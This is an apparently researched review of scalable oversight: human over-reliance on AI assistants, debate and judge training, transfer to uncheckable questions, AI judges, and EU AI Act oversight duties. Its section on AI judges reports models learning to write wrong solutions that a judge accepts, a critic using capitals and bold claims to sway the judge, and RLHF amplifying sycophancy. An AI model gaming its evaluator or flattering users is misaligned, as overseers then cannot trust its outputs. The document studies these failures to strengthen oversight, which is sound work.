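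*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the paper, suggests that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if no one evaluates the model's arguments.

The transcripts don't prove that people followed the rule, because harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, even among people who question the model skilfully. The rule also can't explain the gain on the story questions, where participants had only five minutes with a long story and few would have known the answer already. On those questions, conversation length had no clear relation to accuracy. The rule may account for some of the gain on factual questions, but how much is unknown.

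An invented example shows why the rule matters. A judge must answer 100 two-choice questions and knows the answers to 50. In each cell, the first number is for an early model and the second is for a much better one.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge knows the answer | 30 → 50 | 20 → 0 |
| Judge doesn't know | 30 → 45 | 20 → 5 |

The early model scores 60%, and the judge working alone would score about 75% by guessing on the half they don't know. With the rule, the judge gets all 50 known questions right and 30 of the others, for a score of 80%, and corrects 20 of the model's 40 errors. With the better model, the judge scores 95% using the same rule, but would score the same by accepting every answer. The judge corrects none of the model's five errors because they are all on questions the judge doesn't know.

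The score therefore rises even though the oversight disappears. The judge never caught an error in the bottom row with either model, but the early model made enough mistakes in the top row to hide this.

Experiments on people working with AI show a similar pattern. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of 106 such experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together usually did better than either alone. When the AI was better, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone.

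### Cross-examination and online research

Recchia and colleagues tested whether people can do more than defer to an AI assistant. They chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants got four two-choice questions. They first answered alone and got 55% right. They then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose initial answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

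A tutorial taught the participants methods from the 2022 experiment for questioning the model, such as asking about single facts and restarting the conversation, since the model tended not to contradict what it had already said. Half the participants also read an argument by the model for each answer before they began. This group's final score was 73%, and the other group's was 69%. Anyone who always accepted the model's initial answer would have scored 75%.

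Reading both arguments did help on questions where the model's initial answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Each of the 192 participants had one such question, and 72 answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants drew out a contradiction, pieced the answer together from what they learned, or both. Cross-examination therefore worked in about a fifth of the 192 cases, and some of those successes may have been lucky. It would probably work less often with a model whose mistakes were consistent.

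The main experiment gave people more time and let them use outside sources. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, on much the same subjects. For each question, participants stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and updated their probability. They then researched online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and participants knew only that it was right most of the time but not always.

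Their final accuracy was about 74%. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and people may have become surer of the conclusion each time they confirmed one.

Other research suggests that people rely less on an AI if they have to commit to an answer before seeing its advice. These participants did state a probability first, but most had little to base it on, so they may have had no real view to defend.

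Another ten people answered the same questions using web search but no AI, and got 73% right. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 points in this group, compared with 4 among people who saw only GPT-4's answers. Someone who always agreed with GPT-4 would have scored 75%, so the latter group's narrow spread around 74% suggests that most of them usually agreed with it. The assistant may have helped people who were weak at research and held back those who were strong. But the group without AI was small, and people were not assigned to it at random.

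Confirmation bias may be only part of the explanation. GPT-4 may have made mistakes on questions where online sources are also misleading. If so, people who never saw its answer would also have become more confident in the wrong one. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a larger group without AI and a comparison on only the questions GPT-4 got wrong.

### Evidence without a verdict

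About half of the 106 freelancers also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, it suggested finding the exact meaning of the two verbs offered. The lists didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. In the first of the experiment's two waves, people who had the lists did significantly worse. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

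In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind team (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found a kind of help that worked better. People judged the accuracy of single sentences from Google's Gemini. Specially trained raters had already labelled all 1,918 sentences. The assistant searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, reasoned about each claim in the sentence and gave a verdict.

Jain and colleagues compared nine versions of the assistant with no assistance, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence in its verdict was lowest. The 45% is an estimate from the published averages.

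| What raters saw | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The fullest help in the table helped most when the assistant was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Quotations without a verdict helped less when the assistant was right but did no harm when it was wrong, and only this version significantly raised accuracy overall. Search results alone made little difference, so the benefit apparently came from the selection of quotations. Showing two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts avoided over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because raters had so much to read that they ignored it.

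This fits the freelancers' experience with GPT-4. They read its verdict before doing any research, then became more confident in it. The DeepMind raters who saw only quotations had to reach their own verdict, but their assistant looked for evidence both for and against each claim. An assistant that picked only quotations supporting a false conclusion could mislead raters without stating a verdict.

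### Dividing the work by confidence

Judges don't have to check everything. The DeepMind team ran its AI system up to 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence by the share of runs that agreed with it. The team accepted the AI's verdict where confidence was above 62%, and had people decide the other 280 sentences by majority vote.

The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, and individual people were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 doubtful sentences, the AI was right on only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the majority of unassisted human raters. Leaving the doubtful sentences to the human raters and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the raters also had the search results and quotations, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

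Part of that last gain may come from practice, since Jain and colleagues let people from the earlier rounds take part again. They also chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the cut-off might work less well on new ones.

This reverses the answer-or-defer rule, because here the AI defers to people when it is unsure. It uses people's time well but has a similar weakness. The figures imply that at 91.3% accuracy, about 167 sentences still had a wrong verdict, and for roughly 125 of those the AI was confident and no person checked. Better judges can't correct those errors because they never see them. Organisers would need to send judges a random sample of the confident verdicts too, to find out how often the AI is wrong when it is confident.

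### Paying people to be careful

Several experiments have offered bonuses for accuracy, with little success in reducing over-reliance, which suggests that laziness is not its main cause. In the second wave of their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues offered $15 for each right answer on 45 of the 48 questions, and participants still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing research. Jain and colleagues doubled the hourly pay of raters who reached 80% accuracy. On the doubtful sentences, this had no clear effect on overall accuracy, and raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on it. Unassisted raters with a bonus did somewhat better on the sentences the AI got wrong, at 67.1% compared with 61.4%, but the difference was barely significant.

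The largest test, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), had 2,784 people check figures from company reports on greenhouse-gas emissions. Participants saw ten tables, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and had to accept or reject it. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves to control the errors. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95, by finishing in the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference, but a larger one that more people could win might have.

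Another possible reason is that a bonus may persuade people to compare digits again but won't make them understand an accounting rule. People caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke one of the accounting rules explained in the instructions.

Participants also rejected fewer suggested figures when rejecting one took more effort. Beck and colleagues required half of the participants to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. This group missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and its accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the other group. Where missed errors are the greater danger, organisers should make it as easy to reject a suggestion as to accept it.

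People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it, mainly because they missed fewer errors. They also rejected more correct suggestions, but four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so being quick to reject suggestions helped overall. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the same suspicion could lower a judge's accuracy, so this result may not be a good reason to recruit sceptics.

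### Practising on the assistant's mistakes

Another approach is to let judges see the assistant fail before they have to rely on it. Beck and colleagues tested a weak form of this by making the first three of ten suggestions all wrong for half of their participants and all right for the rest. This made no meaningful difference to how people handled the other seven. But the task gave no feedback, so anyone who accepted the three wrong suggestions had no reason to think the assistant had failed.

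In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the evidence before accepting the aid's advice. They still didn't check everything they should have, and the researchers concluded that exposure to failures might not be enough to prevent over-reliance. Checking more also helps only if the person can recognise an error, which is easier for an operator who can compare a diagnosis with the readings on a screen than for a judge who knows no Lojban.

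Seeing an assistant fail can also make people trust it too little. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it did better than humans overall. So judges need to learn which kinds of cases the assistant gets wrong.

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2022), Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag tried to teach people when to trust an AI system. A program chose examples that illustrated the system's strengths and weaknesses. People worked through them with the system's help and tried to write their own guidelines for trusting it. Those who drew the right lessons did better afterwards. Like feedback that marks answers "right" or "wrong", the method depended on people finding the pattern themselves.

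*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) describes software that finds groups of cases where people trust an AI system too much or too little, and a language model that describes each group in words. A rule might be that the system often misses traffic lights at night. People practise with these rules before they start work, a stage called onboarding. Onboarding improved people's accuracy at spotting traffic lights in blurry pictures but had no clear benefit on multiple-choice questions.

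Such rules are a form of task information about the assistant's errors. But someone has to collect enough known answers to find the patterns, and do it again when the assistant changes. Judges also have to be able to recognise when a rule applies. That is easy if the rule is about night-time pictures, but if the assistant goes wrong whenever a contract case depends on an unstated exception, a judge who knows no contract law won't be able to identify those cases.

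### Train the judge or change the assistant?

In the DeepMind experiments, unassisted raters were right 67.3% of the time on the 280 doubtful sentences. Giving them search results and quotations raised this to 73.3%. In a later round, after many of the raters had gained experience with the task, they reached 74.1% without any help. In this rough comparison, practice improved accuracy about as much as the search results and quotations did, by six or seven points.

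Once raters had practised, the quotations no longer significantly improved their accuracy. Showing them everything, including the assistant's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. The practised raters knew more about checking facts, but a verdict could still mislead them.

Jain and colleagues did not randomly assign people to practise, so some of the improvement may come from weaker raters leaving. The raters also practised checking facts in general and weren't taught to recognise this assistant's errors. A course that taught this might protect them better.

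For now, there is a stronger case for changing the assistant before training judges. Hiding its verdict takes effect immediately, works for untrained judges and doesn't require anyone to know in advance where the assistant fails. Judges still need training when the verdict is what they are judging and so can't be hidden, as with GPT-4's answers about law and surgery. In those cases, organisers should measure judges' accuracy separately for when the assistant is right and when it is wrong.

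The organisers also have to decide what happens when a judge objects. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time, and a judge becomes suspicious of 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, which is quite good. If the questions have two choices and the judge switches every suspicious answer, the judge will correct 3 answers out of 100 and spoil 9.5, and accuracy will fall from 95% to 88.5%. The judge would soon learn from feedback on correctness to stop objecting. If the judge instead sends suspicious answers to an expert who gets them right, the expert checks only 12 or 13 in every 100, and accuracy rises to 98%.

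## Does skill learned on checkable questions carry over to uncheckable ones?

Sending suspicious answers to an expert works only if some expert knows the correct answer. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman wanted a method for questions that no human could otherwise answer, such as which molecules might treat a new disease. He proposed training judges extensively on questions within ordinary human knowledge, where organisers can check the answers, and then moving them to a domain that is "significantly harder and more alien". He called it a big assumption, and an open question, that the judges' skill would carry over.

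### What has to carry over

Judges don't have to settle as many questions in the new domain as they did in training, because Bowman lets them leave a debate at 50-50. But the verdicts they do give with confidence have to be about as reliable as before:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confident, new domain}) \;\gtrsim\; P(\text{right} \mid \text{confident, training domain})$$

Suppose a judge settles 60 out of 100 training debates and gets 95% of those right. If the judge settles only 20 out of 100 in the new domain but still gets 95% of them right, the plan works. If the judge still settles 60 but gets only 75% right, the plan fails, because the judge is still using a rule without noticing that it no longer works.

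The assumption also has to hold when AI debaters have trained to win this judge's verdicts. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that nobody can directly evaluate how well AI agents do on tasks that are hard to supervise, so developers have to predict it from how the agents behave elsewhere. Organisers who train human judges likewise have to predict how well the judges do on uncheckable questions from how they do on checkable ones.

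### Two judges with the same marks

Suppose Ruth approves an answer if she opens the cited study and finds that it supports the claim. Paul approves an answer if it looks careful, meaning that it cites studies, admits its limits and doesn't exaggerate. In 300 training questions, the careful-looking answers happen to be exactly the ones with sound evidence, so Ruth and Paul give the same verdicts and get the same marks. If an AI system then produces a careful-looking answer whose evidence is false, Ruth will reject it and Paul will approve it.

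Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation and so can't show which is true. Paul isn't hiding anything. He may sincerely believe that he judges by the evidence, and feedback on correctness has given him no reason to doubt it.

More questions of the same kind hardly help. Suppose that Ruth and Paul both slip on 10% of questions, and that careful-looking falsehoods make up one question in 100. Ruth would score 90% and Paul 89.2%. Each of them would have to answer about 23,000 questions for the organisers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But if the organisers wrote 20 questions that were all careful-looking falsehoods, Ruth would get about 18 right and Paul about two.

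There is some evidence that people judge partly as Paul does. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to add technical jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a framing established early. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right.

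The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none of them the other way, so ordinary jargon may have a smaller effect. The participants had only one practice round with feedback, so the experiment doesn't show whether more extensive training would have protected them. Organisers could use the same method to make material for such training, though. If they give the more impressive style to the wrong side about as often as to the right one, judges can't do well by favouring that style.

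Organisers can separate two cues like this only if they have thought of both. They can partly make up for this by asking judges to name the evidence behind each verdict, and marking that too. Paul would then have trouble explaining what he had checked. People can make up good reasons afterwards, but it is harder to name the right passage in a study they haven't opened.

Paul's rule has some merit. UK AISI notes that people can judge an expert's trustworthiness from tone, confidence and crispness without being experts themselves, and asks whether AI systems give off similar signals. A judge who can't follow the evidence may have nothing better to go on. But a careful appearance is much weaker evidence of trustworthiness once developers have trained a system for human approval.

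### A test that still reads 90%

Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on questions like those in training, and 55% of the time on questions that are unlike them. If 80% of the live work resembles the training, the judge's overall accuracy is:

$$0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.55 = 0.83$$

The organisers' test draws on the same pool of checkable questions as the training, so it still reads 90%. Out of 100 live verdicts, 17 are wrong, and nine of those come from the 20 unfamiliar questions. The gap widens as the work moves away from what the judge practised:

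| Share of live work unlike the training | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's real accuracy | 90% | 83% | 72.5% | 62% | 55% |
| Accuracy on the organisers' test | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The share of unfamiliar work can also grow unintentionally if developers train an AI system to win this judge's approval.

Organisers could pay experts to settle a random sample of live cases. In a sample of 100, they would find about 83 correct verdicts, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, just enough to show that accuracy is below 90%. This helps when questions are expensive to check but experts can still settle them. If experts can settle only the familiar cases, the sample will also show 90% accuracy.

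### Near and far transfer

Transfer means applying a skill learned on one kind of question to another kind. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, where the new task closely resembles the old one, from far transfer, where the two share only a general principle. Near transfer is common, but far transfer is hard to produce. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) examined training in chess, music and memory, and found that the benefits for other abilities almost disappeared when the comparison group had also done an engaging activity.

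People can know a principle and still not see that it applies. Gick and Holyoak's *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983) describes a puzzle in which a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of people found this unaided. About 30% found it after reading a story about an army that split up to attack a fortress, and about 75% did once someone told them the story would help. Similarly, a judge who has learned to ask for the text around a quotation may not think to ask which years a graph leaves out.

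Richard Nisbett and his colleagues had more success teaching statistics. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (1986), Fong, Krantz and Nisbett taught people that small samples are less reliable than large ones, then gave them everyday problems that didn't mention statistics. A short lesson with worked examples raised the share of answers that used statistical reasoning from roughly 40% to a little over 60%. People who had practised on one type of problem, such as games of chance, did about as well on the others. Fong and Nisbett (1991) tested people again after two weeks. By then they did worse in a subject they hadn't practised than in the one they had, but still better than people without training.

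Longer training can also carry over. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) found that two years of graduate study in psychology raised students' scores on everyday problems in statistics and research methods by about 70%. Medical students gained about 25%, while law and chemistry students hardly changed. So the benefit depended on what students studied, not just on being in graduate school.

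The best evidence for a general skill in weighing arguments comes from argument mapping, in which students draw diagrams showing which claims support or attack a conclusion. *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning* (van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming, 2004) reported gains of about 0.8 standard deviations over one semester on a general test of critical thinking. That would move an average student above almost 80% of the class's starting scores. However, the students chose the course instead of being randomly assigned to it.

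These results give some support to Irving and Askell's hope that skill at weighing arguments carries over where expertise doesn't. But the change of domain was fairly modest in all of them. The topic changed, say from dice to sport, but the principle stayed the same, an educated person could still understand the problems, and nobody was trying to make the principle fail. All of these conditions would change at once for a judge facing a strong AI system on a question beyond human knowledge.

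The evidence on confidence is less encouraging, because calibration training carried over unevenly in experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff and by Kelly and Mandel. Bowman's plan depends on judges knowing when to stay at 50-50, so it could fail if calibration transfers poorly, even if the judges keep their skill with arguments.

### Holding some domains back

The direct way to test the plan is to train judges in some domains and test them in others where the expertise gap is larger. For example, judges could practise on stories, contract law and short programs, then take a test on medicine and physics. A randomly chosen half would get feedback during practice, and nobody would get any during the test.

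Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists requirements for debate experiments that also apply here. The false answers have to be plausible, and a complete proof must not fit into the debate. The judge needs to be able to check some facts. For example, if only the debaters had seen a coin toss, no argument could settle how it landed. Human debaters must not reveal by tone or hesitation that they are lying. They also need practice, because even a poor judge would do well against unpractised liars.

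Organisers should include expertise gaps of several sizes. If trained judges lead untrained ones by eight points where the gap is small, four where it is wider and one where it is widest, there is little reason to expect an advantage at even wider gaps. If the lead stays at eight points throughout, there is some reason to hope it will carry over to uncheckable questions, although these are still outside the range tested.

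Such an experiment would be expensive, because the organisers would need roughly 7,000 verdicts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 77% in the held-out domains. With only two held-out domains, the results would also be limited evidence about other new domains, however many questions each contained.

Two 2026 papers review earlier debate research, and neither describes an experiment testing whether trained human judges carry their skill over to uncheckable questions, though someone may have run one in another field. Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2024, giving judges feedback on easy questions and then withholding it on hard ones. The judges did well, but the easy and hard questions both tested reading, and the study had no untrained group for comparison.

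An experiment in one of those papers, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested a different kind of transfer with untrained judges. People read an AI debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. For example, the debate might be about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, and the question might be about an accident in 2000. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it. The paper concludes that the benefit carries over, partly because people who were asked about the debated claim itself reached almost the same accuracy, 57.6%.

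The evidence for this is weak. The 58.4% was not significantly above chance (95% interval 49% to 67%), and the true difference between the two groups could be anywhere from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. Even a clear result would mostly have shown that people who learn a fact can use it again. For example, someone who finds out that supersonic airliners carried passengers will do better on the accident question without having become a better judge.

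### From human judges to AI judges

Even excellent human judges are too slow for much of AI training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. One million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a typical reader about 50 hours, and training needs verdicts on many thousands of attempts. Developers therefore need an AI judge, which they can train on human verdicts.

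Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo on the verdicts from the NYU experiment and from Khan and colleagues to predict which side a human judge would favour and how strongly. Before fine-tuning, the model was overconfident and agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants are right only half the time. Afterwards, it was more accurate and better calibrated on debates and consultancies it hadn't seen.

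A smaller model, Llama 3 8B, then learned to debate against copies of itself, with the AI judge's confidence as its reward. As the debaters got better at winning, the judge's accuracy rose by four points. The judge had never seen transcripts from these debaters in training, so its skill carried over to new debaters, though still on the same kind of story question. Training consultants in the same way to persuade the judge didn't make it more accurate.

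Arnesen and colleagues also checked whether the debaters had learned arguments that work in general or only on the judge they had trained against. They showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had no training on human verdicts. The two judges ranked the debaters almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, so some of what they had learned probably worked only on the judge used in training.

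An AI judge trained on human verdicts learns what people decide, which isn't always correct. Suppose human judges are right on 84 questions out of 100. A shared misconception leads them all to get ten questions wrong, and the other six errors are random slips. An AI judge that learns the usual human verdict could avoid the slips and reach 90%, but it would still get those ten wrong. Bowman described an alternative in which his colleagues fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude 2 on the correct answers. That avoids copying human misconceptions, but it requires an answer key, so the AI judge's skill, like a human judge's, would still have to carry over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones.

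More recent work doesn't use human verdicts. In the paper that accompanies Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used an off-the-shelf model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge and never updated it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect this to become normal, with each generation of AI judging the training of the next. People would design the debate rules, audit the results and revise the rules.

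The task was competition mathematics. When a stronger model was trained on the judge's verdicts alone, its rewards kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7%, and stayed there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

The critic was also learning to fool the judge. It used bold type and capitals, and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They had kept the true answers out of the training but used them to measure accuracy, so they could tell whether a change to the rules had worked. Without known answers, developers would have had to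 spot the problem from the critiques alone.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied how AI judges handle a critic's objections in code and logic puzzles. Debate clearly helped in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. In those three, the judge nearly always checked the critic's claims, for instance by tracing the program on the input said to break it. In the other two, the judge had checked the claims in only 31% and 53%, respectively, of the debates where it reached a correct verdict. One judge dismissed a valid objection by citing a special case that the program didn't contain.

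Elasky and colleagues don't know whether their results extend to tasks without clear answers. They suggest first testing the judge on a small labelled sample of the new work, which still requires known answers. Organisers can see whether a judge, human or AI, checked a claim even when nobody knows the right verdict, so they could at least find out whether the habit of checking carries over. Frequent checking doesn't guarantee correct verdicts, but a judge who stops checking in the new domain has probably lost much of what training taught.

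### Which human errors get passed on

A preference for flattery is the clearest example of the shared human preferences that AI judges pick up. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match a user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that if raters favour answers that agree with the user, the reward learned from their choices will also be higher for those answers, and further training can amplify this bias.

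According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers in the human data. Correcting for length alone can push the model towards other features that raters like, most likely flattery and a confident tone.

AI judges also have faults that they didn't get from people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human raters. The models and the raters favoured agreeable answers about equally, but the models favoured jargon and vague statements much more than the raters did. Training human judges better would do little to fix those two faults.

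Feedback on correctness could reduce people's taste for flattery where there is an answer key, because judges learn when they have approved a flattering wrong answer. But flattery is hardest to catch when the user's opinion can't be checked, and Bowman left open whether the lesson would carry over to those cases. Developers can instead correct the reward model directly. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that scores answers on a list of named features and had learned to reward flattery, even though the written principles behind its training data discouraged it. The paper proposes preventing the model from giving flattery a positive weight. This doesn't require an answer key, but it works only for faults already on the list.

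## How far can an institution rely on trained human overseers?

Hospitals, banks and public authorities already have people check the decisions of AI systems, although nobody has shown that skill gained on questions with checkable answers carries over to questions without them. The European Union's AI Act will require such checks for "high-risk" systems. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), these include systems used in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Institutions will have to give the job to competent, trained people, but the Act doesn't expressly require institutions to show that these people catch errors.

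### What the AI Act requires

The Act divides the duties between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, the organisations that use it. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

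The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum. As with majority votes, the second check adds little if the same lookalikes fool both people.

Deployers are responsible for training overseers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A loan officer who can spot a bad refusal but can't overturn it lacks authority, and one who has to review 40 applications an hour, with 90 seconds for each, arguably lacks support. Deployers can otherwise organise their own staff as they choose, though they must monitor the system and keep its automatic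 logs for at least six months.

Companies still have these duties even if a person makes the final decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, delaying its provisions on overseers' competence and automation bias without changing their wording. The high-risk rules had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Lawmakers delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, whereas the Commission had wanted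 to link them to how ready the supporting measures were.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applies. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers of any AI system to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. They now have to take measures to support its development, but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The lawmakers thought the stricter duty unsuitable for some organisations and burdensome for small ones. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms in *AI literacy* that the Act requires neither standard courses nor certificates. It recommends that organisations keep records of their training and evaluate whether it met its objectives. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if someone comes to harm.

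### Does anyone have to prove that the training works?

None of these provisions sets a test, pass mark or maximum miss rate for overseers. "Necessary competence" is still a stronger requirement than Article 4, because a person who can't find a system's errors arguably isn't competent to oversee it. Once the rules apply, a regulator could ask companies for evidence of that competence. Many would currently have little to offer. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, they tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

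Official guidance had not settled this question by late November 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) help organisations decide whether a system is high-risk, not whether its overseers are competent. Most of the technical standards were still in preparation in May. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was also collecting comments on a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some deployers must complete before using a high-risk system. The Act requires the assessment to describe how the deployer will carry out human oversight, but a deployer could describe a training course accurately without knowing whether anyone learned from it.

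The AI Act's duty on automation bias is especially hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should require awareness of the bias instead of regulating the bias itself. They also object that the duty falls mainly on providers, although the bias depends partly on the work setting. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases an overseer must review. Awareness is not enough either, since Recchia and colleagues' freelancers over-relied on GPT-4 even though they knew it was sometimes wrong.

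*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* sets out a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist might confirm that the system has a stop button and that staff have attended a course. In an experiment, staff would review a realistic mix of right and wrong outputs, and the organisers would count the errors the staff missed.

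### Green's objection, and the replies

Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on overseers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies on government use of algorithms. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that research gave little reason to think people could provide the oversight these policies expected, because people often defer to bad advice and overrule good advice.

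His second objection was that oversight policies can do harm. An agency may get approval for a flawed algorithm because a person will check it, and that person then takes the blame when something goes wrong. Suppose overseers catch 30% of errors and never spoil a correct decision. With a system that is wrong in 5% of cases, they reduce the error rate to 3.5%. But if the agency accepts a system that is wrong in 10% of cases because overseers will check it, the final error rate is 7%, which is worse for the public than the 5% from the first system with no overseers.

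Green wanted agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. He didn't conclude that agencies should remove the human overseers.

Some replies accept much of this but look for conditions under which oversight could work. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux proposed treating overseers as democracies treat officials, by assuming that they may fail and adding checks such as collective decisions, limited terms and a duty to give reasons. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Baum and colleagues argued that overseers need the power to intervene, enough understanding of the situation, control over their own actions, and suitable intentions. These proposals would rule out some arrangements that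 have no chance of working, but an overseer could meet all these conditions and still miss most errors.

Another reply is that trained people may succeed where ordinary people fail. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) provides some support for this. Participants had to find a person among the candidates that a face-recognition system had picked from a database of passport photographs. Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better, but a group of highly trained and experienced facial examiners was 20 percentage points more accurate than either group. Job experience alone had apparently not improved the officers' accuracy. The examiners' lead may have come from selection as much as from training, but either way the institution could have found out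 who was good only by testing them.

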